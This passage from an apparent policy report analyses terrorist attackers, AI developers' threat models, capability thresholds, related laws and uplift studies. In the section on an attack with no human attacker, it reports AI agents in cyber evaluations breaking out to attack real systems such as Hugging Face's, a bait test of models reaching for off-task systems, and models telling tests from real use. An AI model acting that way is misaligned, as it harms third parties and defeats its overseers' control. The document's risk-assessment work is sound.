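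The cult ran candidates for parliament in 1990 and lost every race. It began working on biological weapons the same year. Its members released biological agents several times over the following years, but none of these releases is known to have killed anybody, and the bacteria they released in Tokyo in 1993 turned out to be a harmless strain.

Aum did better with chemical weapons, though not by much at first. It started making sarin in 1993 and built a factory meant to produce it by the tonne. The factory had repeated accidents and leaks and never reached full production. The cult twice tried to murder the leader of a rival religious movement with sarin. Both attempts failed, and in one an attacker was badly poisoned. In June 1994 members attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto where judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult were staying. The judges survived, but eight other people died.

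The investigators then wrongly suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported that the authorities had found traces linked to sarin near one of Aum's compounds. The cult then destroyed much of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new batch for the subway attack, which killed 14 people.

Zhang estimates that Aum's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, compared with roughly $900,000 for the September 11 attacks. Aum therefore spent about 77 times as much as al Qaeda, but its two sarin attacks killed 22 people, while the September 11 attacks killed close to 3,000.

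Aum's case is good evidence that money, trained staff and years of work don't guarantee a weapon that kills on a large scale, but weaker evidence that such a group could never succeed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a study published in 2011, compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most pulls of the trigger do nothing. Aum kept trying after each failure, and in its last months newspaper reporting and the fear of a raid disrupted it more than any technical obstacle did. With another year undisturbed, it might have killed many more people or had another run of accidents, and a single case can't show which was more likely.

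### Lorries and drones

On 14 July 2016 Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a lorry into the crowds on the seafront at Nice and killed 86 people, nearly four times as many as Aum's sarin killed. He had hired the lorry a few days earlier. Islamic State claimed the attack, but investigators found little sign that it had directed him. He did not act in complete isolation, though, and a French court later convicted eight people in connection with the attack. Even a simple plot can leave traces, but it leaves fewer than a complex one, and investigators have less time to find them.

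Shamsud-Din Jabbar, a US Army veteran who had declared his support for Islamic State, drove a hired pickup truck into New Year crowds in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. He killed 14 people with the truck, which anybody with a driving licence could have hired, before the police shot him. He had also placed two homemade bombs nearby, but neither exploded.

Commercial drones require more of an attacker, who has to arm them and learn to fly them under pressure. Islamic State managed this in Iraq, where one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in October 2016. The general in charge of US special operations later called such drones his forces' most daunting problem of that year. The drones killed far fewer people than the group's bombs, but they let it strike soldiers whose side otherwise controlled the air. Other armed groups have since used drones too. The Colombian authorities blamed a drone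 flown by dissident guerrillas for an attack on a police helicopter in August 2025 that killed at least 12 officers.

An armed group that holds territory can lose ten drones in practice flights and improve the eleventh, while a lone attacker usually gets one attempt. The same product can therefore suit an insurgent group long before it suits a lone attacker, even if both can afford it.

### Do cheap technologies spread to violent groups?

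Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American security scholar, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that violent groups take up technologies that anybody can buy or copy. Governments restricted nuclear weapons through secrecy and tight control of materials, but dynamite, and later the Kalashnikov rifle, were openly available, and violent groups around the world adopted them. Cronin expects the same of new technologies that are cheap, effective, useful for many purposes, available off the shelf, and easy to use, carry and hide. Terrorists tend to wait until a technology has matured, so she does not expect them to adopt the very latest inventions.

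Her argument is therefore closer than it first appears to the research on terrorists' conservatism in choosing weapons. Both imply that an attacker would prefer a shop-bought drone to an experimental one. In the early 1990s, Aum bought remote-controlled helicopters for an attack but crashed them. About twenty years later, Islamic State succeeded with drones that hobbyists could fly out of the box.

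If Cronin is right, violent groups should take up a suitable technology fairly soon after it goes on sale, whereas the conservatives would expect most attackers to stay with guns and bombs until somebody has shown that the new thing works. The use of drones supports Cronin, since Islamic State was killing people with them within about four years of easy-to-fly camera drones going on sale. Vehicle attacks fit the conservatives' view, because cars and lorries had been in every large city for generations before ramming became common in the 2010s, after jihadist propaganda had recommended the tactic and earlier attackers had shown what it could do.

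Dynamite and the Kalashnikov are also both technologies that spread, and a fair test needs some that did not. Hobbyists have been able to buy simple gene-editing kits for about a decade, yet START's data include no attack with a living biological agent in that time. Cronin could rightly answer that such kits are not an effective way to hurt people. But that answer makes the assessment depend heavily on effectiveness, and an assessor often cannot tell whether a new technology is effective for violence until somebody has used it that way.

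Her list is still useful for deciding which technologies to watch, but the research on conservatism is a better guide to how many attackers will use them at first, usually very few. Chatbots fit most of the list because they are cheap, easy to use and made for many purposes. If attackers behave as they have before, most who use chatbots will want help with an ordinary attack. On the day of the New Orleans attack, an American soldier set off an explosion in a hired truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning.

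### Describing attackers for AI tests

AI developers have to make similar judgements before they release a model, and their descriptions of attackers vary widely. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic described its cyber attacker fairly fully, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced" without saying how much money that meant. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

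Similar terms can describe people with different levels of skill. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", which could include somebody who has never studied science. Two companies might therefore both report that their models give beginners little help, but mean different people.

Zhang proposes a shared way to describe attackers, mainly for developers who plan to publish a model's weights. These developers cannot withdraw the weights once others have copied them, so they have to consider attackers before release. Zhang submitted the taxonomy to Tsinghua University as a master's project in June 2026, and it appeared online in August. It rates an attacker on six attributes.

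| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into existing chatbots | Gets AI to do what the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None of any relevance | Mastery, with new ideas |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | What anybody can buy or download | Large permanent facilities |
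| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Five of the attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which makes 12,500 possible combinations. No developer could test them all, so someone has to decide which attackers are plausible. Data on past plots can help, and Zhang uses some of them to set the tiers for money and time. The time data are hard to compare, though, because the figures for physical attacks measure preparation, while those for cyber attacks measure how long an intruder went unnoticed in a network.

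The taxonomy is deliberately limited to what an attacker is able to do. It leaves out attackers' aims and their need for secrecy, which are much of the reason most terrorists choose ordinary weapons. A developer could fill in all six rows for a rich, skilled and patient group without asking whether any such group wants to use the weapon.

The tiers are also hard to apply. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with little money but access to a university laboratory. Zhang says the researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products, but assigns them to the tier for people who run their own models. The other example is a criminal group of five that rents its infrastructure, but Zhang assigns it to the tier for attackers who control their own. These mistakes are small, but if the taxonomy's creator makes them, two companies could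 easily rate the same attacker differently.

### How the assumed attacker changes a result

The examples are more convincing as a guide to designing tests. The graduate researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang would recruit people with doctorates and test whether the model helps them plan. The criminals know computers better than they know their targets, so he would test whether the model can supply what they don't know about their targets over several sessions. An evaluator who described both as "moderately capable" might run the same test for both and learn little about either.

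The choice of attacker matters just as much when interpreting a result. Suppose tests show that a model plans experiments about as well as a trained scientist but gives little help with the practical work.

| Assumed attacker | What the result suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Little immediate danger, because he cannot carry out the plan | Whether he could learn the practical work in a few months |
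| Trained group | Possibly serious help, because its members can already do the practical work | Whether the group can get materials and stay hidden |
| State programme | A small gain, because it employs its own planners | Whether the model would speed up a large programme |

Trials with novices are useful for assessing novices, but a developer who ran only those trials could honestly report a reassuring result that is almost no help in assessing a group like Aum. It would be equally misleading to test only leading experts, find that they gained nothing, and conclude that a graduate student would gain nothing either.

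Money and time affect the result through the number of attempts. Suppose a model completes a task in 3% of tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.03)^n$$

If each try independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 14% with five tries and 95% with a hundred. A tester who allows only five is implicitly assuming an attacker with little time or money. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers let them do more computation. Tests that allow little computation may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. But a hundred tries help only an attacker who can tell which one worked. A hacker can often check immediately by running a program, while each check in a laboratory uses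 up materials, takes weeks and may attract attention.

States are the hardest attackers to test for, because a company can recruit students to stand in for novices but cannot easily assemble the staff and facilities of a weapons programme. Its evidence is therefore weakest for the attackers with the most resources. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, which does not mean that the model would help them.

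## Building a threat model for a frontier AI system

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Test scores alone cannot settle this, because a model may excel at a task that is not an obstacle for attackers. Developers therefore write threat models, each of which is an explicit account of an attacker, the attacker's goal, the steps to reach it and the point at which a given technology helps. They use these threat models to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

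### From a feared harm to a threshold

The procedure works backward from a harm, as an attack tree does, but it ends with a statement about what a model can do:

1. Choose a severe harm, such as thousands of deaths from a disease.
2. Name an attacker, with a definite level of skill, money and time.
3. List the steps that this attacker would have to complete.
4. Find the step that now stops most such attackers.
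5. State the AI ability that would get them past it.
6. Set a capability threshold at that ability, and choose tests that could show whether a model has it.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 untrained people set out to make a weapon, and AI help raises their chance of getting through the practical work from 1% to 20%.

| Stage | Chance of getting through without AI | People left without AI | People left with AI |
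|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| Getting materials | 50% | 400 | 400 |
| Practical work | 1% | 4 | 80 |
| Carrying out the attack | 25% | 1 | 20 |

In this example, AI that makes the practical work easier raises the expected number of successful attacks from 1 to 20. If the AI had instead made planning perfect, the number would have risen only to 1.25, so a developer who tested planning alone could raise a false alarm. But once the practical work is easier, perfect planning would add five more attacks. Developers therefore have to redo the analysis as models improve, because an ability that hardly mattered before may become important.

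### A biological and a cyber pathway

A threat model for the biological pathway could define the harm as an outbreak that kills thousands of people, and the attacker as somebody with a basic technical background but little laboratory experience. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The practical stages probably stop most people. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological releases are not known to have killed anybody. A beginner with written instructions may not recognise that something has gone wrong.

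A model would therefore help such a person most by giving expert guidance that responds to his mistakes. OpenAI sets its High threshold at roughly this point. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done without the model.

An expert attacker can already do the laboratory work, so his hardest step may instead be inventing something that existing defences are unprepared for. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could complete the whole process without a human if connected to suitable equipment. OpenAI thinks that spreading the ability to create such a threat could lead to millions of deaths.

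There is little evidence about where attackers fail, because very few have tried to make a biological weapon. If most would fail at getting materials or at releasing the weapon, a model that teaches laboratory work would add less danger than the threshold implies.

The cyber pathway might start from an attack that disables hospitals, banks or power supplies and costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The attacker could be a criminal group that already breaks into poorly defended companies. It has to choose a target, get in, extend its access and do the damage before anybody stops it. It usually fails to get into well-protected targets, because that may take a zero-day, a flaw the defenders do not know about, and few people can find one. The dangerous ability for a model to have is finding zero-days and turning them into working attacks without an expert's guidance, which is one of the two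 ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber.

The Preparedness Framework's High threshold for cyber deals mainly with a shortage of labour. A group that can attack only a few companies at once could attack far more if a model automated the work. The threshold does not specify the attacker, though the matching tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, refers to help for "small organizations".

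In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways AI could contribute to a cyber attack: "uplift", where it helps a person carry out the attack, and "autonomy", where it carries out the attack itself from start to finish. The attacker's skill matters much less with autonomy, since the attacker supplies little more than the goal. A biological threat model depends heavily on whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, but a cyber threat model may soon depend more on how many people can access the AI than on how skilled they are.

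### OpenAI's five tests

A developer could run this procedure on any harm, so it needs a way to choose. OpenAI measures a capability closely and prepares safeguards in advance if the risk passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
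- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Whether an outcome passes the fourth test, novelty, depends on how the assessor describes it. OpenAI lets the description include the scale, the attacker and the cost, so mass poisoning by one untrained person might count as new even though mass poisoning does not. This is sensible because a technology can be dangerous by making an old crime easier. But it also makes the test easy to pass, since an assessor can make almost any crime look new by specifying the attacker and the cost narrowly enough.

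OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline, and its High threshold for biology explicitly uses that year. A fixed year prevents developers from overlooking risk that builds up over several models. If each of five successive models made an attacker 50% more likely to succeed than the last, each change might look modest, but together they would make him more than seven times as likely to succeed. However, a comparison with 2021 cannot show how much a new model adds for someone who could use another developer's model instead.

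Under a separate clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger but do not remove it, because if the least protective developer kept weakening its safeguards, several others could weaken theirs too and still remain slightly more protective.

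The tests also lead OpenAI to list nuclear risks only for further research, even though few weapons could kill as many people as nuclear ones. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk, and an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to expect AI to help an attacker less, but they also mean that OpenAI gives its closest attention to dangers it can test for, which may not be the worst ones.

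### Four developers' frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Four of the best known start from somewhat different places.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026, defines its weapons thresholds by both attacker and harm. At CB-1, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. At CB-2, it could significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to produce novel weapons whose effects could go far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

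Neither of these levels quite covers a team of trained chemists making a known weapon, as Aum did. Such a team is more skilled than the attacker in CB-1 and is attempting less harm than CB-2 describes. In practice, safeguards against novices would probably hinder the team too, but a model might still give chemists valuable help that a novice could not use.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on expected harm. Its weapons threshold concerns whether help to attackers with low to medium resources would add to expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm comes closest to what an assessor wants to know, because it combines the chance of an attack with its consequences. But the threshold is hard to apply because it does not specify how many deaths count as severe.

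In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, mapped the scenarios that could lead to them and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing the model. If a model gave significant help but could not enable a whole scenario, Meta would not release it. Meta revised the framework in April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. OpenAI says the 2025 version helped inspire its five tests.

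| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does the whole job itself | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the search for useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack, unaided |
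| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-1: helps people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2: helps stronger teams make novel ones | No formal threshold comparable to CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected severe harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Outcomes include the spread of known weapons to less skilled attackers and the creation of new ones by skilled attackers | Outcomes include the automated takeover of a well-protected company and large-scale fraud |

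Meta's approach makes it easier to notice unexpected routes to a harm, because the analyst starts with what could happen to people. It was also the only one of the four to list widespread fraud as a catastrophic outcome, though each victim might lose only a modest sum. But "uniquely" is a demanding standard, because a model could double the number of successful attacks without uniquely enabling any of them, if some attackers could already succeed without it.

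### Harm thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds for harm than OpenAI has. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that sets them at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, does not rely on the numbers alone. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
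- carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore combines a threshold for harm with a list that includes the traditional weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a chatbot helped a man plan a lorry attack like the one in Nice, which killed 86 people. The deaths would exceed the threshold, but the definition would not cover the attack because a lorry is not a CBRN weapon and a person would be in control. It could cover a dirty bomb that killed nobody if the clean-up and other losses exceeded $1 billion.

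The cyber part covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, a condition Liu and colleagues call "autonomy". A hacker who directs a model closely could do $10 billion of damage without meeting that part of the definition. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion is a cruder version of OpenAI's "net new" test.

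The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through serious crimes by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. Amendments in 2026 brought the act into line with California's definition, including its lower threshold of more than 50 people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

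The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. The four systemic risks it names are CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The AI Act instead requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security that can spread at scale. The code does refer to deaths when it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a single death is enough for a deadline to apply.

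| Source | Minimum harm | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyber attacks and serious crimes, evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | No number; significant impact that can spread at scale | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
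| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement |

By these figures, an attack on the scale of September 11 would exceed both OpenAI's threshold and California's. The Oklahoma City bombing would fall short of OpenAI's threshold and meet only the numerical part of California's.

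OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk to include risks of more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in losses. California's law also counts serious injuries, so the two might differ on an attack like Aum's on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people and injured thousands. OpenAI could still count such an attack, because its definition includes risks above those thresholds without excluding others, but this wording is looser than the law's.

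Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes a company's choice of thresholds more important, because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

### Why CBRN and cyber attacks dominate

The main reason developers give is severity. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work addresses lesser harms. Developers can also learn from small harms. They can tighten a safeguard after a wave of scams, but doing so after an epidemic had begun would be too late.

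Chemical, biological and cyber risks also suit the available tests. Experts can check a model's answers to laboratory questions, and a computer attack either works or fails. It is much harder to test in advance whether a chatbot would make shootings more common, because that depends mostly on how many people want to commit one.

Applied to three kinds of misuse, OpenAI's criteria seem to give these results:

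| Test | Novice makes a known biological weapon | AI helps with a bomb or a shooting | AI helps with millions of small frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through tests of laboratory help | The knowledge is, the number of attacks is not | Hardly, before release |
| Severe | Yes | Very rarely | Possibly, in total |
| Net new | Probably, for that attacker | Mostly not | Possibly, in scale or cost |
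| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Ordinary explosives and shootings mainly fail the severity and novelty criteria. Yet they account for about three-quarters of recorded terrorist attacks, and will probably account for most requests to chatbots for help with violence. Developers forbid such use under their general usage rules and train their models to refuse it, but they set no capability threshold for it that would delay a release.

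Small attacks can also cause many deaths in total. If AI help led to 100 additional attacks that each killed two people, about the historical average for terrorism, 200 people would die. That is more than died in the Oklahoma City bombing, but no single attack would come near 50 deaths, let alone thousands.

OpenAI used its criteria to drop persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025. It argued that manipulation by AI often needs society-wide solutions, and that it could deal with political misuse through its own rules and investigations. This reasoning is plausible for one misleading conversation but less convincing for a campaign that reaches millions, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The company now has to consider manipulation under the EU code, though it calls its approach there exploratory.

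Critics say that starting from familiar categories makes developers miss unfamiliar dangers. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

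The scores deserve some caution because they measure what the documents promised in 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of the people who did the scoring. The complaint about unknown risks is still strong. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center applied its warning methods to al Qaeda's work on CBRN weapons but never to hijacked aircraft. A developer with excellent biological tests could similarly fail to examine other threats.

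A different objection concerns priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with international contributors, lists crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among the most pressing present risks. It says these have already done considerable harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood.

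The same report still recommends capability thresholds for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, and a quick response to those that are frequent and fast-moving. This division is reasonable and partly supports the developers. Its weakness is that a threshold can delay a release, whereas a promise to respond quickly usually cannot, so the frequent harms may get only whatever attention is left over.

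### The threshold decisions of 2026

Reaching a threshold commits the developer to stronger safeguards. The developer can still release the system, and it decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's first Critical designation shows how much judgement this involves. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's new model, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cyber. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

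The threshold requires a model to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published evidence covers only a few systems, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could attack many more. This inference was cautious because, if it was wrong, the company would mainly have lost time and business. OpenAI had sometimes made earlier decisions with less evidence. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

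On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The company had decided that its safeguards, including tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities, reduced the risk enough to release the model.

OpenAI may well have followed its Preparedness Framework in making that decision, but outsiders cannot easily check. The 2025 edition says that OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but does not set that standard. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach in July, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It set new security requirements and, on 28 August, restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it designated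 Astra as Critical. Stelling and colleagues had criticised developers for promising to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have done so. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* said more mildly that OpenAI was "looking to evolve" it. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 update, and no new edition appears to have come out by the end of November.

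Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI now does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and placed it at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company treats the model as a possible source of serious help to people with basic training who want a known weapon, but does not think it would help a stronger team enough to produce something far worse than past catastrophes. This result is not directly comparable with Astra's, because CB-1 concerns weapons and Astra's Critical rating concerns computers. CB-1 is closer to OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

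OpenAI has since proposed a broader kind of threshold. On 30 November, it called for leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies could compare perplexity scores more easily than judgements about novices and laboratories. But a perplexity score does not identify an attacker or a harm, so developers would still need threat models to decide which safeguards each score requires.

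### An attack with no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human attacker directed them. Astra was not involved. Anthropic later found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal.

A misuse model does not fit this case because it assumes an attacker who wants to cause the harm but lacks a skill needed to do it. The agents had only a task to complete, and they already had the skill. Their training and the isolation of the test environment should have held them back. A capability threshold can show how much damage a model could do, but not whether it would attack someone its instructions did not include.

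OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covered this. It discusses safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a "misaligned" model, which acts against its developer's or user's intentions. It requires such safeguards before large-scale internal use of models at the High cyber level. But it lists the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction only as a subject for research. The announcement about Astra gives the two pathways equal standing and says the second applies during development as well as after release.

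A threat model for the second pathway should describe the task given to the AI model and the ways it might cheat, rather than an attacker's aims. It should also list the networks, passwords and tools the AI model can reach, rather than an attacker's money and equipment. The test then has to measure what the AI model tends to do as well as what it can do.

After the breach, OpenAI built such a test, giving models very hard tasks from the same cyber evaluation and leaving surrounding systems as bait. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model's good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than its failures there.

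The laws cover part of this. California's list includes unsupervised cyber attacks and the EU's includes loss of control, although the Hugging Face breach is not known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors examine unintended behaviour separately from deliberate misuse and include models a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach especially supports the second recommendation, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer could have misused them.

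## Measuring how much an AI system helps an attacker

A threat model shows where an AI system might help an attacker. To find out how much it would help, researchers compare people who have the system with similar people who do not. The difference in their chance, speed or scale of success is the system's uplift. Researchers cannot run real attacks, so they use harmless laboratory work, written plans or simulated computer networks. The result depends heavily on what they let the comparison group use.

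### Choosing the baseline

Suppose 12% of beginners using a new AI model succeed at a laboratory task. The table uses invented figures to compare them with three other groups of beginners.

| What the comparison group may use | Its success rate | How many times as likely success is with the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 12 | 110 |
| Internet search | 6% | 2 | 60 |
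| Internet search and an older AI model | 10% | 1.2 | 20 |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three ratios. The comparison with having no tools is nearly useless, because almost every attacker has the internet. The comparison with internet search estimates what AI as a whole adds, which a government would want to know. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the comparison with the older model, provided attackers can actually get the older one.

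Zhang, who proposed the taxonomy of attackers, warns that such comparisons can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Even internet search is a changing baseline. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and researchers running a 2025 trial had to block these to keep AI away from their comparison group. But stricter blocking makes the group less like a typical attacker in 2026, who can open a chatbot as easily as a search engine.

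### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessors should focus on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their baselines were closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For the risk that a downloadable model will help people write fraudulent emails, the steps would be:

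1. Specify the threat model, including who would send the emails and what they want.
2. Estimate the existing risk, such as how much money email fraud already takes.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and checks by banks.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes the fraud more common or more successful than existing tools do.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
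6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. If banks stop suspicious payments equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the email, many better-written emails may cost people little extra money.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on seven kinds of misuse did not clearly assess marginal risk. For example, researchers could show that a model gave a dangerous answer without checking whether a search engine gave the same one. This criticism of the evidence did not mean that the risk was low everywhere. They did judge it low in some cases, including the use of AI to find software flaws automatically, where earlier tools had already shown what to expect. That judgement now looks wrong, since by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra was finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the risk would change as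 models and defences improved, so an assessor can still use their method without accepting that judgement.

Another objection, to the method itself, is that many small increases in help to attackers can add up unnoticed as each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI guards against this by always comparing with the tools of 2021, but other developers use a moving baseline.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rated the biological risk from Beam, the company's first open model, as "Limited", partly because comparable open models were already widely available. This is a reasonable argument about a single release, because attackers would lose little if Reflection AI withheld Beam while they could still download Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that did better on several of the biology tests. But every developer except the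 first to reach a given level of capability can make the same argument, and a comparison with Kimi K3 cannot show whether Kimi K3 was too dangerous to release.

To judge that, or whether the whole series of releases has gone too far, an assessor needs a fixed baseline as well.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do practical biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Because randomisation makes the groups similar on average, a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

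The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques. The AI group could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

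Five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed a core series of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

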